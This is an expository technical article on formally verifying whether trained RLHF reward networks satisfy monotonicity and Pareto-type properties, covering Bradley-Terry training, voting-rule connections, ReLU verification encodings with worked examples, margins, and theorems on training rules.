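# Formally verifying monotonicity and Pareto-type properties of trained reward networks

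## Reward networks, disagreeing raters and what it means to verify a property

A reward network is a neural network that takes an AI system's output, such as a chatbot's reply, and returns a single number meant to reflect how good people would find it. Developers train it on human judgments, then use its scores to train the AI system, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The people who supply the judgments, called raters, often disagree, so one number has to represent many opinions. Researchers have therefore borrowed standards from voting theory. Two of the mildest are the Pareto property, which requires that if every rater prefers one output to another, the preferred output gets the higher reward, and monotonicity, which requires that an output's reward never falls because raters like it more. Formally verifying a trained network means trying to prove that it meets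 such a standard on every input in some range, including inputs nobody has tested.

### From comparisons to a score

Raters usually compare outputs instead of grading them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, describe the standard procedure. A rater sees a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks one. Write $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the other. The network $r_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, scores both, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

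$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training then looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over the data set $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-))}\Big).$$

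If the two responses get equal scores, the comparison adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the loss. It adds 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward training as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

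A common way to build a reward network is to replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that produces a single number. The vector that enters this new layer is the output's embedding.

### One score for raters who disagree

The loss does not depend on who the rater is. Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A to response B, and let $d$ be the score of A minus the score of B. The average loss per comparison is $0.8\log(1+e^{-d}) + 0.2\log(1+e^{d})$, which is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 0.8$, or $d = \log 4 \approx 1.39$. The network therefore ranks A above B for everyone, and the minority's preference only narrows the gap between the two scores.

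*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who needed the information lose a great deal.

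Raters often disagree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. Even on the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

With more than two responses the way the loss settles such conflicts has a name. The Borda count of a response is the average share of raters who prefer it to another response, taken over all the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by exactly this count, provided that every pair is compared equally often and that every response can receive any score independently of the others. The argument is short. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change to any one score leaves the loss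 flat, and this condition works out to

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big).$$

The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so the response with the higher Borda count must also have the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Zermelo's work on paired comparisons.

Borda is one of many voting rules. A developer who minimises the Bradley-Terry loss has in effect picked a voting rule, usually without meaning to, and the choice can change which option wins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 ballots and three options in which three well-known rules elect three different winners. Borda, with two points for a first place and one for a second, gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, although only six voters put C first. Instant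 runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and counts again, elects A. Ranked pairs, which works from head-to-head majorities, elects B.

A rater can also be a principle. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat each written principle, such as "prefer the less toxic response", as a voter. An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues fits this reading. They used a data set in which raters judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and tested the trained networks on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The network trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the network trained on the harmlessness half. The network trained on all the data did so for 25.1%, a compromise that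 nobody chose and that resulted from summing over both kinds of comparison.

### Two minimal demands

The Pareto property, also called unanimity, requires that if every rater prefers output A to output B, the network gives A the higher reward. For example, a user might ask a chatbot how to descale a kettle. Reply A explains how to do it with vinegar, and reply B rudely recommends bleach. If every rater prefers A but the network scores A at 1.1 and B at 1.4, the network violates the property. When the raters are principles, a network that violates the property can give more reward to a response that is less helpful and more toxic than its rival.

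A reward network is monotonic in its rater scores, which measure how much each rater likes an output, if raising one or more scores and lowering none never lowers the reward. Suppose three editors mark a draft summary 6, 7 and 5 out of 10. The writer corrects a wrong date, and the second editor raises their mark to 8 while the other two keep theirs the same. If the reward drops from 2.3 to 2.1, the network violates monotonicity.

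These are weak requirements, since a network that copied one rater's scores and ignored everyone else's would meet both. Full agreement is also rare in a large group, though Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it is more realistic with a handful of principles. Halpern and colleagues instead defend the Pareto property on the grounds that a network that violates it goes against the strongest consensus raters can express. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) notes that every standard voting method satisfies the property, then proves that standard reward training can violate it.

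A wrong order between two replies would do little harm if the reward served only as a report card. But developers train the chatbot to maximise it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The ideal result of that training has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes towards high reward. In the kettle example the gap is 0.3. With $\beta = 10$, training multiplies the odds of the bleach reply against the vinegar reply by $e^{3}$, about 20. So a chatbot that started out equally likely to give either answer would end up recommending bleach twenty times as often. Halpern and colleagues warn of just this magnification. They also stress that raters only ever compare a sparse sample of possible responses, whereas the chatbot under training can produce any response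 at all, including ones in regions where nobody has checked the reward. Repairing the reward does not settle everything, since a reward with good properties need not produce a chatbot that shares them.

### Functions made of linear pieces

Much of the work on proving properties of trained networks deals with ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks. Each unit in such a network computes $t$, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs $\max(0,t)$. A unit is active when $t$ is positive and inactive otherwise. Once the set of active units is fixed, only additions and multiplications by constants remain, so the network computes an affine function of its input (a linear function plus a constant). The network's graph therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at creases.

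A toy reward network for two raters with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ between 0 and 10 needs three units:

$$r(s_1,s_2) = \max(0,s_1) + \max(0,s_2) - 2\max(0,\,s_1-6).$$

When $s_1$ is at most 6, the third unit is inactive and the reward is $s_1 + s_2$, which increases with both scores. When $s_1$ is above 6, the unit is active and the reward is $12 - s_1 + s_2$, so a higher score from the first rater lowers the reward. The scores $(6,5)$ give a reward of 11, but $(8,5)$ give only 9, which violates monotonicity. The Pareto property also fails, because both raters prefer an output with scores $(8,5)$ to one with $(6,4)$, yet the preferred output has a reward of 9 and the other has 10.

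In a network this small, one can inspect both pieces by hand. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reports that the number of pieces may grow exponentially with the number of layers, which makes inspection by hand infeasible. The ReLU form does not guarantee good behavior either, since *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that ReLU networks can represent every continuous function with finitely many linear pieces, including non-monotone ones.

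### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that receives a network, a region of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write its task as deciding whether

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)),$$

where $f$ is the network, $P$ describes the region and $Q$ the demand on the output. The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions from five measurements, among them the distance and angle of an intruder. One of its properties says that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict".

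Verifiers attack the question from behind. They search for an input that lies in the region and breaks the demand. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds on the entire region. For the toy reward network, a verifier that receives the region of scores from 0 to 6 would certify monotonicity. On the region from 0 to 10 it would return a counterexample pair such as $(6,5)$ and $(8,5)$. (Properties that compare two inputs need some rewriting before they fit the formula above.)

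The third possible result is that the program gives up or runs out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that gives 10 points for a correct verdict of either kind, gives nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and deducts 150 for a wrong verdict. When two tools contradict each other, the one that reports a violation has to produce the counterexample, because the organisers can check it by running the network on that input. This check is not always conclusive, because computers round their arithmetic and a very small violation on one machine may not appear on another.

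Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every property that is true. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. A verifier that is both reaches the right verdict if it has enough time, but the time needed can be long. In 60,000 checks on image classifiers described by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 contest, hit its limit of 1,000 seconds 2,994 times.

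A proof of this kind covers every point of its region, including the infinitely many that no data set contains, while a test score covers only the sort of data someone collected. Developers commonly judge a reward network by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which are comparisons kept back from training. Accuracy is the share of these pairs on which the network scores the rater's choice higher. It is an average, and an average can stay the same while individual results change. When Jha swapped the experts' labels for the crowdworkers', the ranking of six chatbots did not change, despite the reversals on single items. Cordeiro and colleagues recall that even the most accurate image classifiers can change their answer when a picture is altered imperceptibly, and their accuracy was not measured on these altered pictures.

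A network can be provably monotone and still be useless, for example if it gives every output a reward of zero. The proof also typically applies to an idealised network with exact arithmetic, which may differ slightly from the program that runs.

### The rule, the network and the sample

The question "does it have the Pareto property?" can be about a training rule, one trained network or a list of examples, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

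A training rule, such as "minimise the Bradley-Terry loss over linear functions", can be said to guarantee a property if it yields a network with that property on every data set. Ge and colleagues define Pareto optimality in this sense. Establishing such a guarantee requires a mathematical proof, and a single data set on which the rule fails refutes it. The proofs usually assume that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, which real training may miss. They also differ in which responses they cover. Ge and colleagues consider a fixed list of responses that raters have ranked, while Hollender and Kraiczy also require the property to hold for comparisons absent from the training data, because reward networks have to score new responses.

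Verifying a property means establishing whether a particular trained network has it. The weights are fixed, and how they were produced doesn't matter, since a training rule that sometimes fails can still produce a network that passes. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, states monotonicity as a rule about a given network $N$: for all inputs $x$ and $y$, if $x \le y$ in every coordinate that counts, then $N(x) \le N(y)$. Evaluating the network point by point cannot confirm a statement about all pairs from a continuous range. Confirming it requires a proof over a stated region, while one counterexample pair is enough to refute it.

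Counting violations shows whether the property held on the examples tried. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) takes a finite list of outputs, collects the pairs on which all raters agree, and counts how often a reward puts such a pair in the wrong order. One confirmed violation proves that the network lacks the property on any region containing that pair. It does not by itself show that the training rule is at fault, since the training run may have stopped short of the minimum. A count of zero proves nothing beyond the list. For example, a million test pairs would all pass on the toy network if the first rater's scores never went above 6.

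## Writing the two properties as constraints on inputs and outputs

A verifier checks only the statement it is given, so proving that a trained reward network is monotonic or has the Pareto property starts with writing the property as conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. This is easiest when the network takes the raters' scores as inputs, harder when the scores are linear functions of an embedding, and harder still when each rater is also a network.

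### Rater scores as inputs

An aggregation head is a network whose inputs are the rater scores $s = (s_1,\dots,s_n)$ and whose output is the reward $f(s)$. Write $s \le s'$ if $s_i \le s'_i$ for every rater $i$. Monotonicity over a region $S$ of scores is then

$$\text{for all } s, s' \in S:\quad s \le s' \;\Rightarrow\; f(s) \le f(s').$$

The Pareto property has strict inequalities on both sides:

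$$\text{for all } s, s' \in S:\quad s_i < s'_i \text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; f(s) < f(s').$$

On a box, where each score has its own range, the Pareto property is stronger than monotonicity because ReLU networks are continuous. If $s \le s'$, raising every coordinate of $s'$ by a small amount $\varepsilon > 0$ gives a point that every rater strictly prefers to $s$, so by the Pareto property its reward is higher than $f(s)$. Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero gives $f(s) \le f(s')$, and continuity extends this to points on the upper edge of the box. The converse fails because a constant function is monotonic but lacks the Pareto property.

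Some heads also take inputs that aren't scores, such as the length of the reply. These must have the same values in both of the inputs being compared, or a change in length could be mistaken for an effect of the scores. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) therefore splits the features into a monotone group and the rest, and searches for the worst violation with the rest held fixed. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) defines a counterexample pair more narrowly, as two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in feature $i$, with $x_i \le x'_i$ and $f(x) > f(x')$.

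On a box, checking monotonicity one feature at a time is equivalent to checking all features together. Raising the scores one after another leads from $s$ to $s'$ without leaving the box, and if the reward drops overall, it must drop on one of these steps. On other regions, the one-at-a-time check can miss every violation. Suppose $S$ contains only outputs to which two raters give identical scores, so that $s_1 = s_2$. No two points of $S$ differ in just one coordinate, so the check passes for every function, including $f(s) = 2 - s_1 - s_2$, which falls whenever both raters' scores rise.

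### A head that looks monotonic at its corners

Take two raters with scores between 0 and 1, and the head

$$f(s_1,s_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_1+s_2) - 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1-s_2-0.5).$$

At the corners of the square, $f(0,0)=0$, $f(1,0)=0.25$, $f(0,1)=1$ and $f(1,1)=2$. Five of the six pairs of corners are ordered, and in each the higher corner has the higher reward. The raters disagree about the remaining pair, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so neither property applies to it.

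The trouble is in the interior. The second unit becomes active when $s_1$ exceeds $s_2$ by more than 0.5, which happens on a triangle that covers an eighth of the square. There the formula reduces to

$$f(s_1,s_2) = 0.75 - 0.5\,s_1 + 2.5\,s_2,$$

so each extra point from the first rater lowers the reward by half a point. Moving from $(0.6, 0)$ to $(1, 0.01)$ raises both scores, yet the reward drops from 0.45 to 0.275. This one pair violates both properties. The largest possible drop is 0.25, between $(0.5,0)$ and $(1,0)$.

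### Turning a property of pairs into a property of one input

Verifiers typically decide statements about one input at a time, but no single run of a network can violate monotonicity. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, call such a property a 2-safety property, because a counterexample is a pair of runs of the same program. They handle it with self-composition, a technique from program verification that places two copies of the program side by side and treats the two inputs as one longer input. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, write this out for neural networks, call the result a product network, and use it to check that a classifier treats similar people alike. Wurm's 2025 paper uses the same construction for monotonicity.

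For the two-rater head, the construction starts from the weights of the single network:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b_1=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Next, stack the two inputs into one vector $z=(s_1,s_2,s'_1,s'_2)$. The first layer of the product network contains $W_1$ twice, with zeros elsewhere, so the copies cannot affect each other:

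$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&-1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&-1\end{pmatrix} z+\begin{pmatrix}0\\-0.5\\0\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

After the ReLUs, the output layer subtracts the first reward from the second. Its weights are $(-1,\;1.5,\;1,\;-1.5)$, and its output is $d(z)=f(s')-f(s)$. A violation of monotonicity is now a single point $z$ in a four-dimensional box that satisfies

$$s_1-s'_1\le 0,\qquad s_2-s'_2\le 0,\qquad d(z)<0.$$

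The pair found above becomes $z=(0.6,\,0,\,1,\,0.01)$. The four units output 0.6, 0.1, 1.01 and 0.49, so $d=-0.6+0.15+1.01-0.735=-0.175$, which is the drop from 0.45 to 0.275. Monotonicity has a direction, so the signed difference $d$ is enough to check it. Khedr and Shoukry test for equal classifications, so they need an absolute value at the output, which they build from two ReLUs as $|a|=\max(a,0)+\max(-a,0)$.

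Some verifiers accept only a range for each input and cannot take the condition $s\le s'$ directly. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, handle this by placing a small hand-built network in front of the two copies. For full monotonicity, it would receive any two points $a$ and $b$ and output their coordinatewise minimum as $s$ and maximum as $s'$. These outputs always satisfy $s\le s'$, and every ordered pair can be produced this way. The front network needs only ReLUs, since $\max(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+b$ and $\min(a,b)=-\max(-a,-b)$. A second hand-built network at the end outputs a number that is non-negative exactly when the pair satisfies the property. Boetius and Leue prove that the combined network passes an ordinary check exactly when the original network has the two-input property.

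### An encoding that demands too much

The theorem holds, but the property in the same paper's monotonicity example is stronger than monotonicity. The network's output should not increase when input $i$ increases, and the paper defines the pairs to compare as all $x^{(1)}, x^{(2)}$ with $x^{(2)}_i\ge x^{(1)}_i$, with no condition on the other coordinates. The front network in the example takes the minimum and maximum of coordinate $i$ and passes the remaining coordinates of the two points through separately, so the missing condition isn't just shorthand.

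For a reward that should not fall, the printed condition requires $f(s')\ge f(s)$ whenever $s'_1\ge s_1$, regardless of how $s_2$ changes. The head $f(s)=s_1+s_2$ is monotonic but fails this condition, because going from $(0,1)$ to $(0.5,0)$ raises the first score while the reward drops from 1 to 0.5. Only heads that ignore the second rater can satisfy the condition, because if two inputs have the same first score, the premise holds in both directions and their rewards must be equal.

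The correction is to add $x^{(2)}_k=x^{(1)}_k$ for every $k\ne i$. The front network then takes one point $x$ and one extra number $t$. It replaces $x_i$ with $\min(x_i,t)$ for the first copy and with $\max(x_i,t)$ for the second. This reduces the number of inputs from $2n$ to $n+1$. Boetius and Leue's formalism can easily express the condition, and their fairness example requires the compared individuals to be equal in everything except the sensitive attribute.

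A verifier would not detect the error in the printed version. It could return a valid counterexample to that formula, and a developer might then discard a monotonic network. This error is at least cautious, since a proof of the stronger statement would also prove monotonicity. The one-at-a-time check on the diagonal is too weak, so a proof establishes less than it appears to. A quick safeguard is to test each encoding on tiny networks with obvious answers, such as $s_1+s_2$ and $-s_1$, before trusting it on a trained network.

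### Raters as directions in an embedding space

Most reward networks do not receive rater scores. Their input is an embedding $x$, a vector with $d$ entries, and an encoding has to say what each rater thinks of it. Ge and colleagues model a rater as a fixed direction $v_i$ in the embedding space, with score $v_i\cdot x$. If the directions are the rows of a matrix $V$, then $Vx$ lists all the rater scores, and monotonicity becomes

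$$Vx\le Vy\;\Rightarrow\; r(x)\le r(y).$$

Wurm (2025) calls a condition of this form a total monotonicity rule and allows any matrix with rational entries. When $V$ is the identity matrix, the rule is the condition for an aggregation head. For other choices of $V$, the product network stays the same because the premise $V(x-y)\le 0$ is still a list of linear inequalities.

The matrix can also hold a coordinate fixed if it includes both the row that selects $x_k$ and the negative of that row. These give $x_k\le y_k$ and $-x_k\le -y_k$, so the two values must be equal. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) leaves out these rows for the other coordinates when it describes monotonicity in one coordinate as the case where the matrix selects that single coordinate. Taken literally, this description gives the over-strong condition from Boetius and Leue's example.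 The paper's formal definition is correct, since it allows the two inputs to differ only along the chosen coordinate.

Because a linear rater's preference between $x$ and $y$ depends only on the difference $y-x$, Hollender and Kraiczy state the Pareto property over directions of comparison instead of over a list of responses. A linear reward $r(x)=\theta\cdot x$ never falls in any direction that every rater likes or is indifferent to exactly when $\theta$ is a weighted sum of the raters' preference vectors with no negative weights. This equivalence is Farkas's lemma, a classical result on linear inequalities, and a linear program can test whether such weights exist.

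### Raters that are networks

A developer may score toxicity with one classifier and helpfulness with another. Each rater is then a network $q_i$, and the premise of the Pareto property, $q_i(x)<q_i(y)$ for every $i$, is no longer linear in the inputs. The query must include every rater network and the reward network, each evaluated at both $x$ and $y$, so three raters and one reward network require eight evaluations.

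VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, originally couldn't express this, because a query in version 1.0 could refer to only one network with one input and one output. Cordeiro and colleagues note that properties relating several runs needed special tooling. Users worked around the limit by merging the networks into one file. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) points out that users then verify a different file from the one they deploy, and that the solver can no longer share information between identical copies of a network.

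Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, remove the restriction. A query can now declare several networks, and an "equal-to" clause marks one as a copy of another, a feature for which they name monotonicity as a use. Apart from a version line and the bounds on the scores, the query for the two-rater head is short:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input S float32 [2])
  (declare-output R float32 [1]))
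(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input T float32 [2])
  (declare-output Q float32 [1]))
(assert (<= S[0] T[0]))
(assert (<= S[1] T[1]))
(assert (< Q[0] R[0]))
```

The assertions describe a violation, so the head is monotonic over the stated bounds if no pair satisfies all of them. Rater networks would be added as further declarations, with assertions that give them the same input as the reward network. An "isomorphic-to" clause covers networks with the same structure but different weights, so it suits raters trained from a common design. According to Roy and colleagues, such declarations make a solver much more efficient by letting it reuse bounds derived for one network when it analyses another.

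### What the exact property forces

The exact conditions are very restrictive for an embedding reward network, because monotonicity lets the reward depend on the embedding only through the rater scores. If two embeddings have the same scores, $Vx=Vy$, then $Vx\le Vy$ and $Vy\le Vx$ both hold, so monotonicity gives $r(x)\le r(y)$ and $r(y)\le r(x)$, and therefore $r(x)=r(y)$. The reward must then stay constant along every direction $u$ to which all raters are indifferent, meaning $Vu=0$.

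The Pareto property might seem to escape this, because its premise is false when the scores are equal. It doesn't escape if the network is continuous, the region is convex and has an interior, and there is at least one direction $w$ that every rater likes, meaning that all entries of $Vw$ are positive. The argument has four steps:

1. Take $x$ and $y$ in the interior of the region with $Vx=Vy$. For a small $\varepsilon>0$, the point $y+\varepsilon w$ is also in the region, and every rater strictly prefers it to $x$.
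2. The Pareto property gives $r(x)<r(y+\varepsilon w)$. Letting $\varepsilon$ go to zero gives $r(x)\le r(y)$.
3. The same argument with $x$ and $y$ swapped gives $r(y)\le r(x)$, so the rewards are equal.
4. If $x$ or $y$ is on the boundary, move both slightly towards a common interior point $c$, to $(1-\lambda)x+\lambda c$ and $(1-\lambda)y+\lambda c$. These points are in the interior and still have equal rater scores, so their rewards are equal. Letting $\lambda$ go to zero gives $r(x)=r(y)$.

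The second step uses only $r(x)\le r(y+\varepsilon w)$, so the same conclusion follows if the property permits ties and forbids only wrong orders.

For a ReLU network one can be more specific. On each linear piece, let $g$ be the gradient, the vector of slopes of the reward. Monotonicity requires that $g\cdot w\ge 0$ for every direction $w$ with $Vw\ge 0$, and by Farkas's lemma this means

$$g=V^{\top}\lambda\quad\text{with all }\lambda_i\ge 0.$$

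So on every piece, the reward must be a constant plus a weighted sum of rater scores, with nonnegative weights that may differ from piece to piece. With three raters and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, at least 4,093 independent directions must have no effect on the reward anywhere in the region, even at embeddings that no text produces. Ordinary training does not encourage this, so a trained network will almost certainly violate the condition.

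Other exact two-input properties have the same problem. Non-interference requires that a network's output not depend on a secret part of its input. Wurm (2026) calls the exact version the wrong specification for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will violate the exact condition, typically by too little to matter. Global robustness requires any two sufficiently similar inputs to get the same class, which is impossible where two classes meet. Athavale and colleagues therefore compare only pairs in which the network's confidence on at least one input is above a threshold.

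### Margins

For reward networks, the corresponding relaxation is a margin $m>0$ on the raters' preferences:

$$v_i\cdot y\ge v_i\cdot x+m\text{ for every }i\;\Rightarrow\; r(y)>r(x).$$

Suppose one rater scores an output by its first coordinate and another by its second, all three coordinates run from 0 to 1, and $r(x)=x_1+x_2+0.01\,x_3$. The exact Pareto property fails because both raters prefer $y=(0.001,0.001,0)$ to $x=(0,0,1)$, but $r(y)=0.002$ and $r(x)=0.01$. If the property applies only when both raters prefer an output by at least $m$, that output gains at least $2m$ in reward from the first two coordinates and loses at most 0.01 from the third, so the property holds for every $m$ above 0.005. The reward can therefore depend on $x_3$, which neither rater considers, as long as its effect is smaller than the effect of raising both raters' scores by $m$.

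The two-rater head from earlier also passes with a large enough margin. Its worst case compares $(0.5,0)$, with a reward of 0.5, and $(1,m)$, with a reward of $0.25+2.5m$. The second reward is higher once $m$ exceeds 0.1, so the head never reverses a unanimous preference of more than a tenth of the scale. It still isn't monotonic, because the reward drops between $(0.5,0)$ and $(1,0)$, where one rater's score doesn't change. With a margin, the Pareto property therefore no longer implies monotonicity. A binary search that runs the verifier at each margin can find the threshold, much as Athavale and colleagues search for the lowest confidence at which a network is robust.

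A margin $m$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. Doubling the length of $v_i$ doubles rater $i$'s scores without changing any preference, so the directions need a common scale before anyone chooses $m$. Ge and colleagues use a margin of 1 on the reward in a linear program that looks for a linear reward consistent with given comparisons. The choice of 1 doesn't matter there, because multiplying the weights by a large enough constant turns any positive gap into a gap of at least 1. A trained network's weights are fixed, so the size of the margin matters. For the two-rater head, whose rewards run from 0 to 2, a required gain of 1 would be half the full range.

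Margins also help because linear programs use non-strict inequalities, while a violation of the exact Pareto property is a pair with $Vx<Vy$ and $r(y)\le r(x)$. If $<$ is replaced with $\le$, then $x=y$ satisfies both conditions, and every network appears to have a counterexample. A positive margin rules this out, since no output can exceed itself by $m$. For monotonicity, one can instead minimise $r(y)-r(x)$ over all ordered pairs. The minimum is never above zero, because $x=y$ is allowed, and the property holds exactly when it equals zero.

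### Properties that are too easy to satisfy

Whether a network with a constant reward has the Pareto property depends on how the property is written. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) requires only that a unanimously preferred response $y$ get at least as much probability as its rival $x$, so a chatbot that picks among responses uniformly at random satisfies it. Hollender and Kraiczy require a strictly higher reward for $y$, which excludes the constant network but not one whose rewards differ by a billionth. To exclude that network too, the property must require a minimum gain, $r(y)\ge r(x)+\tau$ for some $\tau>0$.

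The opposite problem is a premise that no pair satisfies. If one rater's direction is $v$ and another's is $-v$, they never agree, so the Pareto property holds for every network, including one that rewards the worst outputs. The same happens with three raters whose directions point 120 degrees apart in a plane, because $v_1+v_2+v_3=0$ means their score changes always add up to zero and cannot all be positive. In general, no direction raises every rater's score if and only if some weighted sum of the raters' directions, with non-negative weights that aren't all zero, equals zero.

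Even where agreement is possible, a large group may seldom reach it. If 20 raters chose at random, all of them would agree on one pair in 524,288. Raising the margin leaves fewer qualifying pairs, and if scores lie between 0 and 1, a margin above 1 leaves none. An easy way to check whether any pairs qualify is to delete the condition on the reward from the query and run it again. If the verifier finds none, a proof of the full property gives no information about the network.

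### When a rater changes a ballot

In voting theory, monotonicity usually has a different meaning, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* defines by comparing two profiles. A profile is the full collection of voters' rankings. If the second profile differs from the first only in that some voters rank $A$ higher, the voting rule must not give $A$ a lower probability in the second. Ge and colleagues use a version called winner monotonicity, under which moving the current winner up in someone's ranking must never make it lose. The Pareto property involves only one profile.

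For an aggregation head, a rater who revises a score after training changes an input, and the encodings above cover that case. When the ballots are training data, a changed ballot leads to a different network. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small example how a comparison that favors a response can lower its score. The reward is linear, $r(x)=\beta\cdot x$, and responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have embeddings $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A rater reports that $a$ is better than $b$. Scoring $a$ above $b$ requires a negative $\beta_1$, which also lowers the score of $a$. With the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty of half the squared length of $\beta$, training on this one comparison moves $\beta_1$ from 0 to about $-0.40$. The scores become about $-0.40$ for $a$, $-0.80$ for $b$ and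 0 for $c$, so the comparison favoring $a$ has put it below $c$, although nobody compared the two.

The gap between the two compared responses did move the right way. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, prove that this holds for a wide class of training methods, provided that training has reached a well-behaved minimum and the new comparison has a very small weight $\varepsilon$. Let $h_y$ and $h_z$ be the gradients of the two responses' scores with respect to the network's weights, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Adding a comparison that favours $y$ over $z$ changes the gap between their scores by approximately

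$$\varepsilon\,k\,(h_y-h_z)^{\top}H^{-1}(h_y-h_z),$$

where $k$ is a positive number. The expression is positive because $H$ is positive definite at such a minimum. The score of $y$ alone changes by $\varepsilon\,k\,h_y^{\top}H^{-1}(h_y-h_z)$, which can have either sign. In the example with $a$ and $b$, it is negative.

Bareilles and colleagues give a condition, on a matrix with a row for every possible response, under which individual scores also move the right way, but they consider it highly unlikely to hold for language models. They also trained six Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward network. After a training step, the chosen response's score sometimes fell, and the rejected response's score sometimes rose. Fageot and colleagues do find linear models that are monotonic in this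 sense and can score new items, for instance when the embedding records which of several categories an item belongs to.

A verifier cannot establish the changed-ballot property, because its query concerns networks whose weights are already fixed, while the property covers every data set and every change in $A$'s favour. If two networks have been trained, one before and one after a single changed ballot, one can run both on $A$ and its rivals and compare the gaps without a verifier. A query that treated the weights as unknowns would also have to state that each set of weights minimises the loss on its own data. Wurm's 2026 paper shows that unknown weights also make the constraints nonlinear, because they multiply unknown activations, and that this moves the problem to a class thought to be harder than ordinary verification.

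## Theorems about training rules: when fitting preferences breaks unanimity

Reward training does not always produce a network with the Pareto property, which is why the trained network needs to be verified. Ge and colleagues showed that training can fail in this way for linear rewards, and later work showed the same for some richer ones. The failures occur even when every rater has ranked every output and training has found the exact minimum of the loss.

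### The linear model

Ge and colleagues take a finite list of outputs, each with a fixed embedding $x$, and a linear reward $r(x)=\theta\cdot x$. Training chooses only $\theta$, as it would if a developer froze a language model and trained a new final layer. The raters are linear too, and each submits a complete ranking of the list. If $n_{ab}$ is the number of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, training minimises

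$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{a\neq b} n_{ab}\,\ell\big(r(b)-r(a)\big).$$

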